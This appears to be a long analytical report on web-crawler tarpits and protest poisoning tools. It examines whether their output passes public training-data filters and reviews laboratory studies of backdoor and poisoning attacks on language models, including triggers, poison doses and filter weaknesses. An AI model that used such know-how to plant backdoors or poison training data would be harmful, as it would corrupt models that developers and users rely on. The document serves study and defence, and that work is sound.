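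Crawlers soon requested more, and by early 2026 Nagy was serving about 30 million garbage pages a day. The maze may have attracted some of that traffic, but crawling was also growing across the web. According to *How a Nonsense Maze Trap Revealed LLM Training Scrapers*, a summary posted by chmaynard, another operator's maze came to receive 99.9% of the programmer's traffic while total traffic did not increase. Neither operator had a similar site without a maze for comparison, so their logs aren't enough to determine whether traps attract crawlers or only divert them.

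The best-known claim of an escape is about OpenAI's crawler, which United Nations University says has "reportedly escaped" Nepenthes. This suggests that advanced crawlers may learn to avoid such traps, but the university gives no log or explanation. GPTBot's 150 million requests to ACPWB show that OpenAI had no general defence against endless sites in 2026, but they don't disprove the claim. A crawler that gives up on slow servers, or stops after a fixed number of pages per subdomain, would leave Nepenthes quickly but could still spend months on Silvers's site.

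### What a trap costs each side

Silvers's figures allow a rough estimate of how much data his experiment transferred. One line in his log records a page of 23,392 bytes. If that page was typical, a billion requests would transfer about 23 terabytes, or nearly 5 terabytes a month. The peak rate partly supports this estimate. At 1.5 gigabits and 1,500 requests a second, pages would average about 125,000 bytes before compression. A fivefold reduction, which is plausible for repetitive web pages, would bring that to about 25,000 bytes, close to the size in the log.

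The server took about 10 milliseconds to answer each request, so answering a billion took about 116 days of processing time. A single process could have handled that over five months if the requests had arrived evenly, but the peak would have needed about 15 processes at once. A supporter donated the computing and network capacity, so Silvers paid nothing for it.

The crawlers' operators received the same 23 terabytes. GPTBot's share was about 3.5 terabytes compressed, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Aaron B's hope that the junk would overwhelm crawlers looks unrealistic at this scale. Hosting companies commonly charge for outgoing data but not incoming, so a transfer can cost the site owner money and the crawler's operator nothing. The operator still has to extract links, store pages and filter them later, but no AI company appears to publish what that costs.

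The balance depends heavily on how the host produces its pages. Nagy's figures for iocaine work out at about one millisecond of processor time per request. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) describes a site owner who used a tiny language model to write the nonsense, and most new pages took about 1.1 seconds to generate. At that speed, Silvers's billion pages would have taken 35 years to generate on the same machine.

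The table estimates the cost of a million requests for several defences. The Nepenthes row assumes an average delay of 17.5 seconds, the midpoint of the 5 to 30 seconds Molnar sets in *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban*. The last row is for a proof-of-work gate, which makes each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before it can see a page. *NGCaptcha* (2025) describes a puzzle that a browser can solve in one to two seconds and the server can check with a single calculation.

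| Defence | Cost to the host | Cost to the crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Iocaine's Markov pages | About 16 minutes of one processor core | Downloading and processing |
| Silvers's assembled pages | Up to 2.8 hours of server time; 23 GB sent | 23 GB received, plus processing |
| Pages from a tiny language model | About 13 days of computing | Downloading and processing |
| Nepenthes with delays | Generating the pages; 200 days of open connections in total | 200 days of open connections in total |
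| Plain blocking | A million short refusals | Almost nothing |
| Proof-of-work gate | A million quick checks | 12 to 23 days of processor time |

A crawler can spread the 200 days of connection time for Nepenthes across many connections open at once. If it fetched the million pages over a month, it would have about seven open at any moment, which would use very little of either side's resources.

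Only the gate clearly makes the crawler compute more than the host, and the extra computing isn't expensive for a large company. If GPTBot had solved a 1.5-second puzzle for every page it took from Silvers, and processor time cost two cents an hour, the bill would have been about $1,250. Visitors who have solved one puzzle often don't have to solve another, which would lower the bill further. The main advantage of gates is that a simple crawler can't solve the puzzle at all. In *NGCaptcha*'s tests, the server refused every script that skipped the puzzle.

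### Trapping compared with blocking

Blocking is too unreliable to be the obvious choice for an owner who only wants to keep a site running. Ryabitsev-Prime describes how it stopped working for the Linux kernel's servers. When his team limited requests from each network address, the bots moved to public cloud services. When the team banned bots by name, they posed as ordinary browsers. The team then banned whole networks, and the bots switched to home internet connections. By 2025 they were arriving from tens of thousands of addresses, each making only one or two requests.

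A trap doesn't fully solve this problem either. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, malmedal (2025) suggested identifying bots by whether they follow a hidden link. Another reader objected that by then the host has already spent resources serving the request. That objection is strong if the address never returns. Malmedal replied that bots working together share the links they find, so a hidden link collected by one can later expose the others and direct them to a server set aside for the purpose. Iocaine's marked links work on the same principle.

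A site owner can also combine a trap with blocking. Nagy started blocking only when requests overwhelmed his maze. Molnar does both from the start, using Nepenthes to detect bots and then blocking those that keep visiting it. A short visit is enough for this, so the host doesn't have to serve pages to a crawler for months.

Large organisations can often afford simpler measures. The IETF, where Silvers gave his talk, immediately discards requests from two persistent bots and has added a network of servers to spread the remaining load, according to heise online's *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers*. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites refused Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. But they point out that blocking Googlebot or Applebot also removes a site from that company's search results, so owners who want to stay in those results still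 depend on robots.txt to opt out of AI training by Google or Apple.

Proof of work doesn't require a site to tell bots from people, but it makes every visitor's computer do extra computation. Ryabitsev-Prime thought it would work on the kernel's servers but wasn't sure the trade-off was acceptable. He was leaning towards separate copies of some services that developers would log in to use, which he considered a defeat for the open web. A protester who wants to damage a model has a different reason to reject gates and blocks, since a crawler that can't get in won't collect the poisoned data.

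## How much protest material reaches archives and passes training-data filters

A server log shows that a crawler took a page, but not whether the crawler's operator kept it. Protesters disagree about whether training-data filters remove the output of tarpits and poisoning tools. Zhang and colleagues found 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about this output. Posters in 11 threads said it gets past the filters, while posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it. The team tested this by following the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and iocaine into a public web archive and through four sets of filters.

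### What Common Crawl stored

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep, so the team searched Common Crawl, which publishes both its stored pages and an index of them. They collected 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit posts and comments and narrowed these to eight sites that people had publicly identified as serving generated content. They then downloaded the archived pages and checked their contents. The table covers six monthly crawls, from January to June 2026.

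| Site | Captures of generated pages | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own server | 14 | 14 |
| The public Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made Markov tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit serves the same small set of pages at many addresses, and Common Crawl stored one page under 13 of them. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain rarely repeat a page, so removing duplicates would discard only 16 of their 525 captures.

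Common Crawl captured no protest material from five of the sites, for different reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only messages telling the crawler to slow down. A third assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page's code without the text. The fourth served ordinary blog posts. The fifth, an independent Poison Fountain relay, did not appear in the archive at all. The tools' developers run all three sites with captures, so the study did not confirm any capture from an ordinary site owner who had joined the protest.

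The true total is certainly higher than 564. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from two sites run by Nagy, iocaine's developer. The team left these out because none of the Reddit posts they collected mentioned the sites. There may also be unannounced Poison Fountain relays, which searching the archive for known errors wouldn't find.

Common Crawl is also a poor guide to what AI companies collect themselves. It recorded 704 captures from these three sites in six months, while GPTBot requested 150 million pages from Silvers's site alone in five months. OpenAI may have discarded nearly all of those pages, but a company with its own crawler probably has far more junk to filter than a developer who starts from Common Crawl.

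### Which filters stop which text

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's server. They classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, and set aside 29 that mixed the two or that their software could not interpret. They also made 4,000 pages with Nepenthes's own generator, which they trained on public-domain books for half the pages and on web text for the other half. They generated another 2,000 pages with a local copy of iocaine.

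The team then rebuilt the curation pipelines behind C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, three public collections of web text that draw on Common Crawl. The table shows the survival rate, the share of documents left after the last filter. For comparison, it includes samples of unfiltered Common Crawl pages and of real technical documentation, which most of Poison Fountain's text imitates.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
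|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survives FineWeb and C4 more often than unfiltered web pages do, mostly because only about a quarter of those pages are in English. Among the unfiltered pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Compared with these English pages, Poison Fountain's text survives much less often under FineWeb and slightly more often under C4, while Nepenthes's text survives far less often under both. The DCLM-baseline figures are of little use for judging poison because that pipeline removes nearly everything. It kept only 1.2% of the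 documents that FineWeb had already accepted.

FineWeb's extraction software, which looks for a page's main text, found none in 1,999 of the 2,000 iocaine pages, so those pages failed before any quality filtering. This happened because this copy of iocaine, unlike Nagy's demonstration site, produced links but no article text. C4 keeps everything on the page and counts the links as text, so a few pages got through.

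Language filters use a text's words and letter combinations to estimate how closely it resembles English. In the DCLM-baseline pipeline, the language filter removed 93.9% of the iocaine pages but let through 99.6% of the Markov pages. Meaningless text can pass if it uses English words in mostly plausible pairs, as the output of a Markov chain trained on English text does.

The quality heuristics are rules of thumb based on simple features of a document, such as its length and how many symbols and common words it contains. Many pipelines use a set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher. Of the iocaine pages, 36.3% passed these rules, compared with 98.3% of real web text. Nearly all the Nepenthes pages passed, because a Markov chain reproduces the word frequencies of its source.

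One Gopher rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Technical documentation breaks this rule easily, probably because it is full of numbers, brackets and operators. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written as documentation and only 0.3% of real documentation. It therefore removes most of this poison because it resembles technical documentation, regardless of the errors in it. C4 doesn't use the Gopher rules and kept about half of each.

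C4 relies more on rules that remove individual lines of a page. One deletes any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, such as a menu item or button label. This rule keeps most Nepenthes pages out of C4, while FineWeb excludes them with a filter that its makers added to the borrowed rules.

The last filter in DCLM-baseline is a classifier, a small model trained to score the quality of a page. It removed most of the Nepenthes pages that reached it. But when the team ran the classifier alone, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. So did 89.7% of the iocaine pages, which earlier filters had always caught first. A different classifier, trained to rate educational value, gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb's own documents 1.14. Again, this may be because documentation looks instructive.

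### Nonsense that ends in a full stop

The blogger's tarpit also produces Markov nonsense, but 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb's filters, compared with 3.0% of those from the Nepenthes maze. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the layout of the blogger's pages and filled it with their own Markov text, using a generator trained on Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. Then they changed one feature of the layout at a time.

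| Version of the page | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt layout, unchanged | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

According to the study's abstract, adding a full stop to each paragraph raises survival from 16.4% to 91.9%. This result holds for one layout in one pipeline. Existing Nepenthes pages pass at a far lower rate, and DCLM-baseline's classifier rejected every page of the same tarpit with or without the full stops.

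C4 drops any page containing a word from a blocklist meant mainly to catch obscene material. It rejected about half the rebuilt pages because Darwin writes at length about sexual selection. When the team trained the generator on modern web text instead, 96.7% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, so passing didn't depend on Darwin's style.

A tarpit's developer could probably get more of its pages through the filters by editing the page template, but the best layout depends on the pipeline. Shortening the paragraphs, for example, ruins a page's chance of passing FineWeb's filters but gives it a small chance of passing DCLM-baseline's. A protester can test a page against the public pipelines but can't know whether a given company's filters resemble them. Someone who runs a tarpit only to waste a crawler's time has no reason to change the template.

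### Faulty code in a code pipeline

Code goes through different filters. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of openly available models for writing code, removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from the code-sharing site GitHub.

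The filters made almost no difference to the share of bad code. Zhang and colleagues checked code documents by hand and found that 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. A syntax check wouldn't help much, because 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code is syntactically valid. Checking for calls to nonexistent functions wouldn't help much either. Among Python documents that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's refer to something that isn't in it, compared with 3.8% of real code.

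StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not websites, so the 93.6% figure estimates what would happen if somebody uploaded Poison Fountain's code to a repository, as Slopinator does. Common Crawl's 14 captures from Poison Fountain's server include ten code documents, all of which pass the StarCoder2 pipeline. But a developer using Common Crawl would normally run them through text filters, and the rule about letters would probably remove many of them.

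### Why correct and incorrect text look the same to a filter

A pipeline has to process billions of documents at low cost, so its filters measure things that a program can count or score quickly. This works fairly well on the ordinary web, because spam, broken pages and keyword lists look different from careful writing. Deliberately poisoned text can look like careful writing even when its content is bad. A filter that counts words or symbols can't detect the error in "Fort Worth Astros", because that requires knowing that the baseball team plays in Houston.

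A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it, and discards documents that are too unpredictable on average. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so the poison was more predictable to the model than real web pages. One wrong version number in a fluent document hardly changes the document's average.

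Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks that other researchers had already shown to work on models. The attacks used film reviews with a hidden trigger, examples that teach a model to write insecure code, and training data that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests when it sees a trigger. The team ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same filters. The two versions' survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Sometimes the poisoned version survived slightly more often, for instance because a fluent answer to a harmful request is longer than a brief refusal and filters tend to discard very short documents.

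### From a captured page to a released dataset

To end up in training data, a page must meet several conditions, only one of which is getting through the filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of inclusion by multiplying the chances of passing each stage. They studied comments that attackers leave on other people's websites, and tested on stored copies to avoid posting anything to a live site.

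In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The team replaced some of those comments with their own text and found that 71.9% of the replacements were still there after extraction. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the quality heuristics. The English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the last three figures gives 5.5%. The chance for a randomly chosen page is then

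0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The factors multiply, so if any one is zero, the result is zero. Graf and colleagues found, for example, that automated adverts never contribute an advertiser's text, because the page's code holds only an empty space that a browser fills separately.

The first factor is no obstacle for a tarpit, since the owner controls the whole site. Filtering is harder to get past. Filters generally judge a page as a whole, so a false comment can pass along with the respectable article above it, but a tarpit page made entirely of Markov-generated text has no better text to help it pass.

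The Nepenthes maze allows a small check of this reasoning in FineWeb, which covers Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the maze in four of its 2025 crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's documents from two of those crawls, which held 36 of the captured pages, and found one page from the maze among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter had scored that page, the one with the phrase about Las Vegas, as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matches the archived copy to the second. At the rebuilt pipeline's survival rate of 3.0%, 1.08 of the 36 pages should survive, so the result fits the prediction, though one page is very little to test it on.

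The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a newer dataset built like FineWeb. About 15 of the 495 Nepenthes documents from early 2026 would survive filtering, as would 38 of the blogger's 55 and probably none or one of Poison Fountain's four archived text documents. That makes about 53 documents from six monthly crawls. At the rate of the two crawls the team searched, six crawls would supply about 1.3 billion documents, so roughly one in 25 million would come from these sites. Even if all 4,353 documents from Nagy's sites also survived, the share would be about one in 300,000. Unannounced relays could raise the share by an unknown amount.

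### What private pipelines may add

The four rebuilt pipelines are all public, and an AI company's private pipeline may include additional checks. One simple check is a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines don't include but any developer could add. When Zhang and colleagues applied one to Nepenthes text after stripping out the page's code, only about 1% of the pages passed. With the code left in, 68.1% of the book-trained pages passed, because page code is highly predictable and makes nonsense look more normal. The filter would remove text from Markov tarpits but not from Poison Fountain.

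Developers can also filter by source. All three captured sites in the main count were named in public Reddit threads, so a company could read those threads and block the sites. This would take little effort and wouldn't require judging whether any particular page is true. It would miss relays that nobody has announced, and blocking a relay's whole address would also discard the genuine pages on that site. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive snapshots of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

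Checking the content itself would take more work. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying factual claims, testing how programs behave, and checking that the software they import exists. A developer could reserve these checks for a small, valuable collection, such as the code it uses late in training, but would struggle to apply them to the whole web.

Some developers already have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which happens to remove certain kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this effect by inserting each of four kinds of poison into at least 250 documents and having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

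| Inserted poison | What had to remain | Share of documents where it did |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with an answer to a harmful request | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, the harmful answer remained in 70.0% of documents, so the rewriting mostly removed the trigger and left the content. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve what a text says, so it keeps false statements but drops odd strings of characters that don't belong in good prose. Rewriting should therefore work well against backdoors that depend on a strange trigger but poorly against fluent falsehoods.

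The test didn't include output from any protest tool. By analogy, most of Poison Fountain's invented facts would probably survive rewriting, while its scrambled phrases might not. One document contains the words "serves success, your not your comfort", which a rewriting model would be likely to tidy up. The effect on Markov text is harder to predict. A model could drop it as gibberish, or turn it into smooth but meaningless sentences that pass the filters more easily. A more capable model than GPT-4o-mini might also correct errors it recognised, if its instructions allowed that.

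### Whether released models show damage

Nobody appears to have demonstrated that protest text has damaged a released model. Zhang and colleagues found a tarpit page in a dataset that developers can download, but they didn't train a model on the output they collected. Demonstrating damage would require comparing a model with a version trained on the same data without the protest material. For a commercial model, only the developer could do that. A user who finds a factual error or buggy code in a chatbot's answer can't trace it to Poison Fountain, because models make such mistakes anyway.

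None of the large AI companies appears to have said publicly how much tarpit or Poison Fountain output it collects, whether it has a filter for it, or whether such text has ever affected a training run. They may be silent because the problem is too small to mention or because they would rather not publicize it. Developers of open datasets, by contrast, publish their filters, so outsiders can test them. Graf's team used the filters from Dolma 3, an open dataset developed by the Allen Institute for AI, where one member of the team works. The team says that current pipelines don't separate a page's main content from what visitors add to it.

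### False pages that chatbots repeat at once

Reports that someone has "poisoned" a chatbot often describe retrieval, which needs no training. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he did this because he had received a tip that changing what chatbots tell people could be as easy as publishing a blog post, and that people all over the internet were doing it.

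In less than a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating Germain's ranking in response to questions about hot-dog-eating journalists. Claude did not present it as fact. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it as more serious.

The chatbots in this account must have found Germain's article while answering, because a developer couldn't have collected it, filtered it and trained a new model on it overnight. The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless quoted the account on his blog under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2026). A comment on his post also suggests that chatbots were retrieving pages as they answered. Within four hours of the post's publication, a reader had pasted in an answer from the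 chatbot Grok, which described Germain's article as deliberately fake and cited Schneier's blog among its coverage. A retrieved falsehood can quickly disappear from a chatbot's answers, because the next search may turn up a correction.

It is harder to tell whether the fake studies from a Swedish experiment entered training data. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, blamed it on looking at screens, and uploaded two fake studies of it to a server for unreviewed papers. Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claims within weeks, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. ChatGPT might have told someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids that they had bixonimania, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test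 Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The chatbots probably found the studies through web search, because their answers came so soon after the upload, but later models could also have trained on the studies before they went offline. Asking a model about bixonimania with web search switched off would help distinguish the two.

Neither case was a protest, and both depended on choosing a subject that no other source covered. Until other people wrote about the stunt, a chatbot that searched for the South Dakota championship would probably have found Germain's page and nothing to contradict it. Tarpits and decoy pages are badly suited to this kind of deception because a chatbot would usually find them through a search engine, and careful owners keep them out of search engines. An ordinary public page can mislead a chatbot much sooner, but it will also mislead human readers.

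## Laboratory tests of poisoned text in language models

Outsiders can't tell whether protest text has damaged a released model, so the best evidence comes from researchers who train their own models with and without poison. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but tarpits and Poison Fountain could at most make a model worse in general.

### The 250-document experiment

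Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, and ran every combination three times.

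Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred tokens picked at random. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To test this, they gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that each token was as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rises in the table are approximate and come from charts Anthropic published.

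| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens, 600 million parameters | Share of tokens, 13 billion parameters | Rise in perplexity by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.00006% | Attack failed |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 240 to 520 |
| 500 | 0.007% | 0.0003% | 355 to 460 |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 poisoned documents worked on both. The gibberish appeared once a model had been trained on between 100 and 250 of these documents. The extra clean text probably made no difference because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean text counteracted their effect.

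Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

### Why protesters cite it

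A promotional page for Poison Fountain says that the Anthropic study inspired the project and proved that a few hundred poisoned documents "can significantly impact LLM performance". Press coverage has encouraged this reading. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* mentions the trigger, but also reports that so little corrupted data "can disrupt models regardless of their size". Nagy made the same unsupported inference about his garbage pages. In Poison Fountain's Reddit community, Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5% of threads contained claims that the poison works, while 16.3% contained scepticism.

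The experiment gives these protesters little support. When the prompt didn't contain the trigger, perplexity stayed low throughout training, even in models trained on 500 documents full of gibberish. The German backdoor didn't visibly harm ordinary performance either. In one test, the team trained Pythia on five batches of only poisoned samples, about 5,000 in all, and then on clean data. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original model's by at most one percentage point.

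The researchers intended this result. They were imitating an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden, and a model that performed badly in general would make its developer suspicious. Someone who wants chatbots to malfunction for everybody needs poisoned text that worsens the model's general performance.

The low perplexity without the trigger doesn't quite prove that tarpit text is harmless. All the gibberish in the poisoned documents followed the trigger, so the model could learn to expect gibberish only there. A Nepenthes page has no such trigger. Experiments with unmarked nonsense are a better guide to the effect of tarpit text, and they used much larger amounts of nonsense.

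Protesters could agree on a trigger of their own. Anthropic notes that someone might put a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages. This could appeal to an owner who only wants chatbots to leave her site alone. But a campaign that anyone can join has to publish its trigger, and a developer can then search for the string and delete every document that contains it. A small secret group would avoid publishing its trigger, but its members would still have to get their pages into the training data. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need.

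### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear rule. Training the model to answer German questions in English worked much better, reducing the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These tests favour the developer because the new examples taught the reverse of the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

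In a more realistic test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). The poisoned text was meant to make an AI agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger. The models then went through ordinary further training that wasn't aimed at the backdoor. When the trigger was text that could plausibly appear in normal work, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Larger models were more vulnerable to both kinds of trigger.

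So a backdoor can survive the training that turns a base model into a product. However, the poison in this experiment was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The attack still sometimes worked at a much lower dose, 0.0005%.

The poison didn't affect ordinary performance, which matters more for general degradation. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Many of the poisoned documents read like normal technical writing apart from one false rule, so they resemble Poison Fountain's text more than the gibberish in the earlier study. A thousandth of the training data is far more than any protest is known to have poisoned.

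Hu and colleagues tested models smaller than the 13-billion-parameter ones in the earlier study, and their work isn't an independent replication because the two teams share members. Nobody appears to have published a pretraining replication on a model above 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

### Training on random text

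Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, came closer to testing what a tarpit might do. They added random tokens, with no trigger or other marker, to about 8 billion tokens of web text until the random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They then trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on this data and measured how well each model predicted clean text.

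The models' prediction error, or loss, rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. For a model with a loss of 3, which is typical for this size, a 1% rise increases perplexity by about 3%. None of the models collapsed, and they kept improving with longer training. The team was surprised that the models trained with noise did slightly better than the clean model on text from Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv.

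Part of the harm was lost training time, since the gap in loss narrowed when the team compared models that had done the same amount of training on clean text. If a fifth of a corpus is gibberish, a developer wastes about a fifth of the computing used for training. That would raise the cost of training, which is what some tarpit owners want, without necessarily breaking the model.

The team's explanation assumes that clean text and noise never look alike. Under that assumption, the preceding tokens are enough to distinguish the two, so a model can learn to predict each separately, and learning to continue gibberish needn't make it worse at continuing English. The team compares this to a multilingual model, for which one language could look like noise in another.

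Besides measuring prediction error, the team used each model's features to classify texts, for example by whether a film review was positive. The table gives the average accuracy on four such tasks, using two kinds of classifier.

| Noise in the training data | Simple linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1%, spread over the vocabulary | 71.3% | 71.6% |
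| 5%, spread over the vocabulary | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, spread over the vocabulary | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, concentrated in one part of the vocabulary | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Noise spread over the vocabulary made almost no difference, even at 20%. The only notable drop, about 1.4 points, came from noise concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, and it disappeared with the better classifier. The concentrated noise raised the loss on clean text less than the same amount of spread-out noise did. Ru and colleagues warn from this that measuring loss alone can miss damage, but one drop of this size is weak evidence.

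Markov text may affect a model differently from random tokens. "The kettle heats the" could begin a real sentence or a tarpit page, so a model can't separate the two kinds of text as easily as the explanation requires. However, a model trained on Markov text learns correctly which words follow each other, even though it learns bad patterns for making sentences and arguments coherent. The experiment with random tokens doesn't measure how harmful that combination is.

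### How damage grows with the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, asked directly how general quality falls as the poisoned share rises. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, then tested both on clean text. Because they were studying overall degradation, they used larger shares than backdoor researchers do. They define the damage as

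Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and found that it approximately follows

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. There is no threshold in this formula at which a model suddenly breaks. The damage shrinks smoothly as the share does, and the exponent a determines how quickly.

In a smooth mathematical model of training, the exponent a should be 2. Suppose a language model has reached the settings that give the lowest error on clean text. Adding a small share ε of poison shifts those settings by an amount proportional to ε. The error curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so the extra error grows with the square of the shift, and so with ε². Cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth, so a small protest would have very little effect.

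The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, so something in real training must break these assumptions. Halder and colleagues suggest that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, so a training method that ignores extreme examples resists poison but also loses useful information. They worked out this trade-off exactly for a simple kind of regression. In one version, the exponent a is ½ when the amount of data grows in proportion to the size of the model, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage only to a tenth. When data is very plentiful, a is 1, and the same cut reduces the damage to a hundredth.

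The exponent of ½ comes from the regression, not from a language model. It would suit protesters much better than an exponent of 2, because small doses would do disproportionately large harm. In the language models, both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models when the team compared models at training lengths matched to their size. Larger models were thus more sensitive to heavy poisoning, but the damage to them also fell faster as the poisoned share shrank. If the same curves held for very small shares, larger models would suffer less from them than smaller ones.

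### False facts

Fluent falsehoods can do harm at much lower shares of the training data than random text. A team led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the New York hospital NYU Langone, tested medical falsehoods in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. One fabricated study supported the claim that opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia is safe. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data, or ten tokens in a million, significantly increased the risk of medical harm from a model's answers.

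The hospital's account lists GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the models the team targeted. Outsiders can't alter the original training data of either, so the result must come from models the team could train itself. The account also doesn't give the size of the increase in harmful answers.

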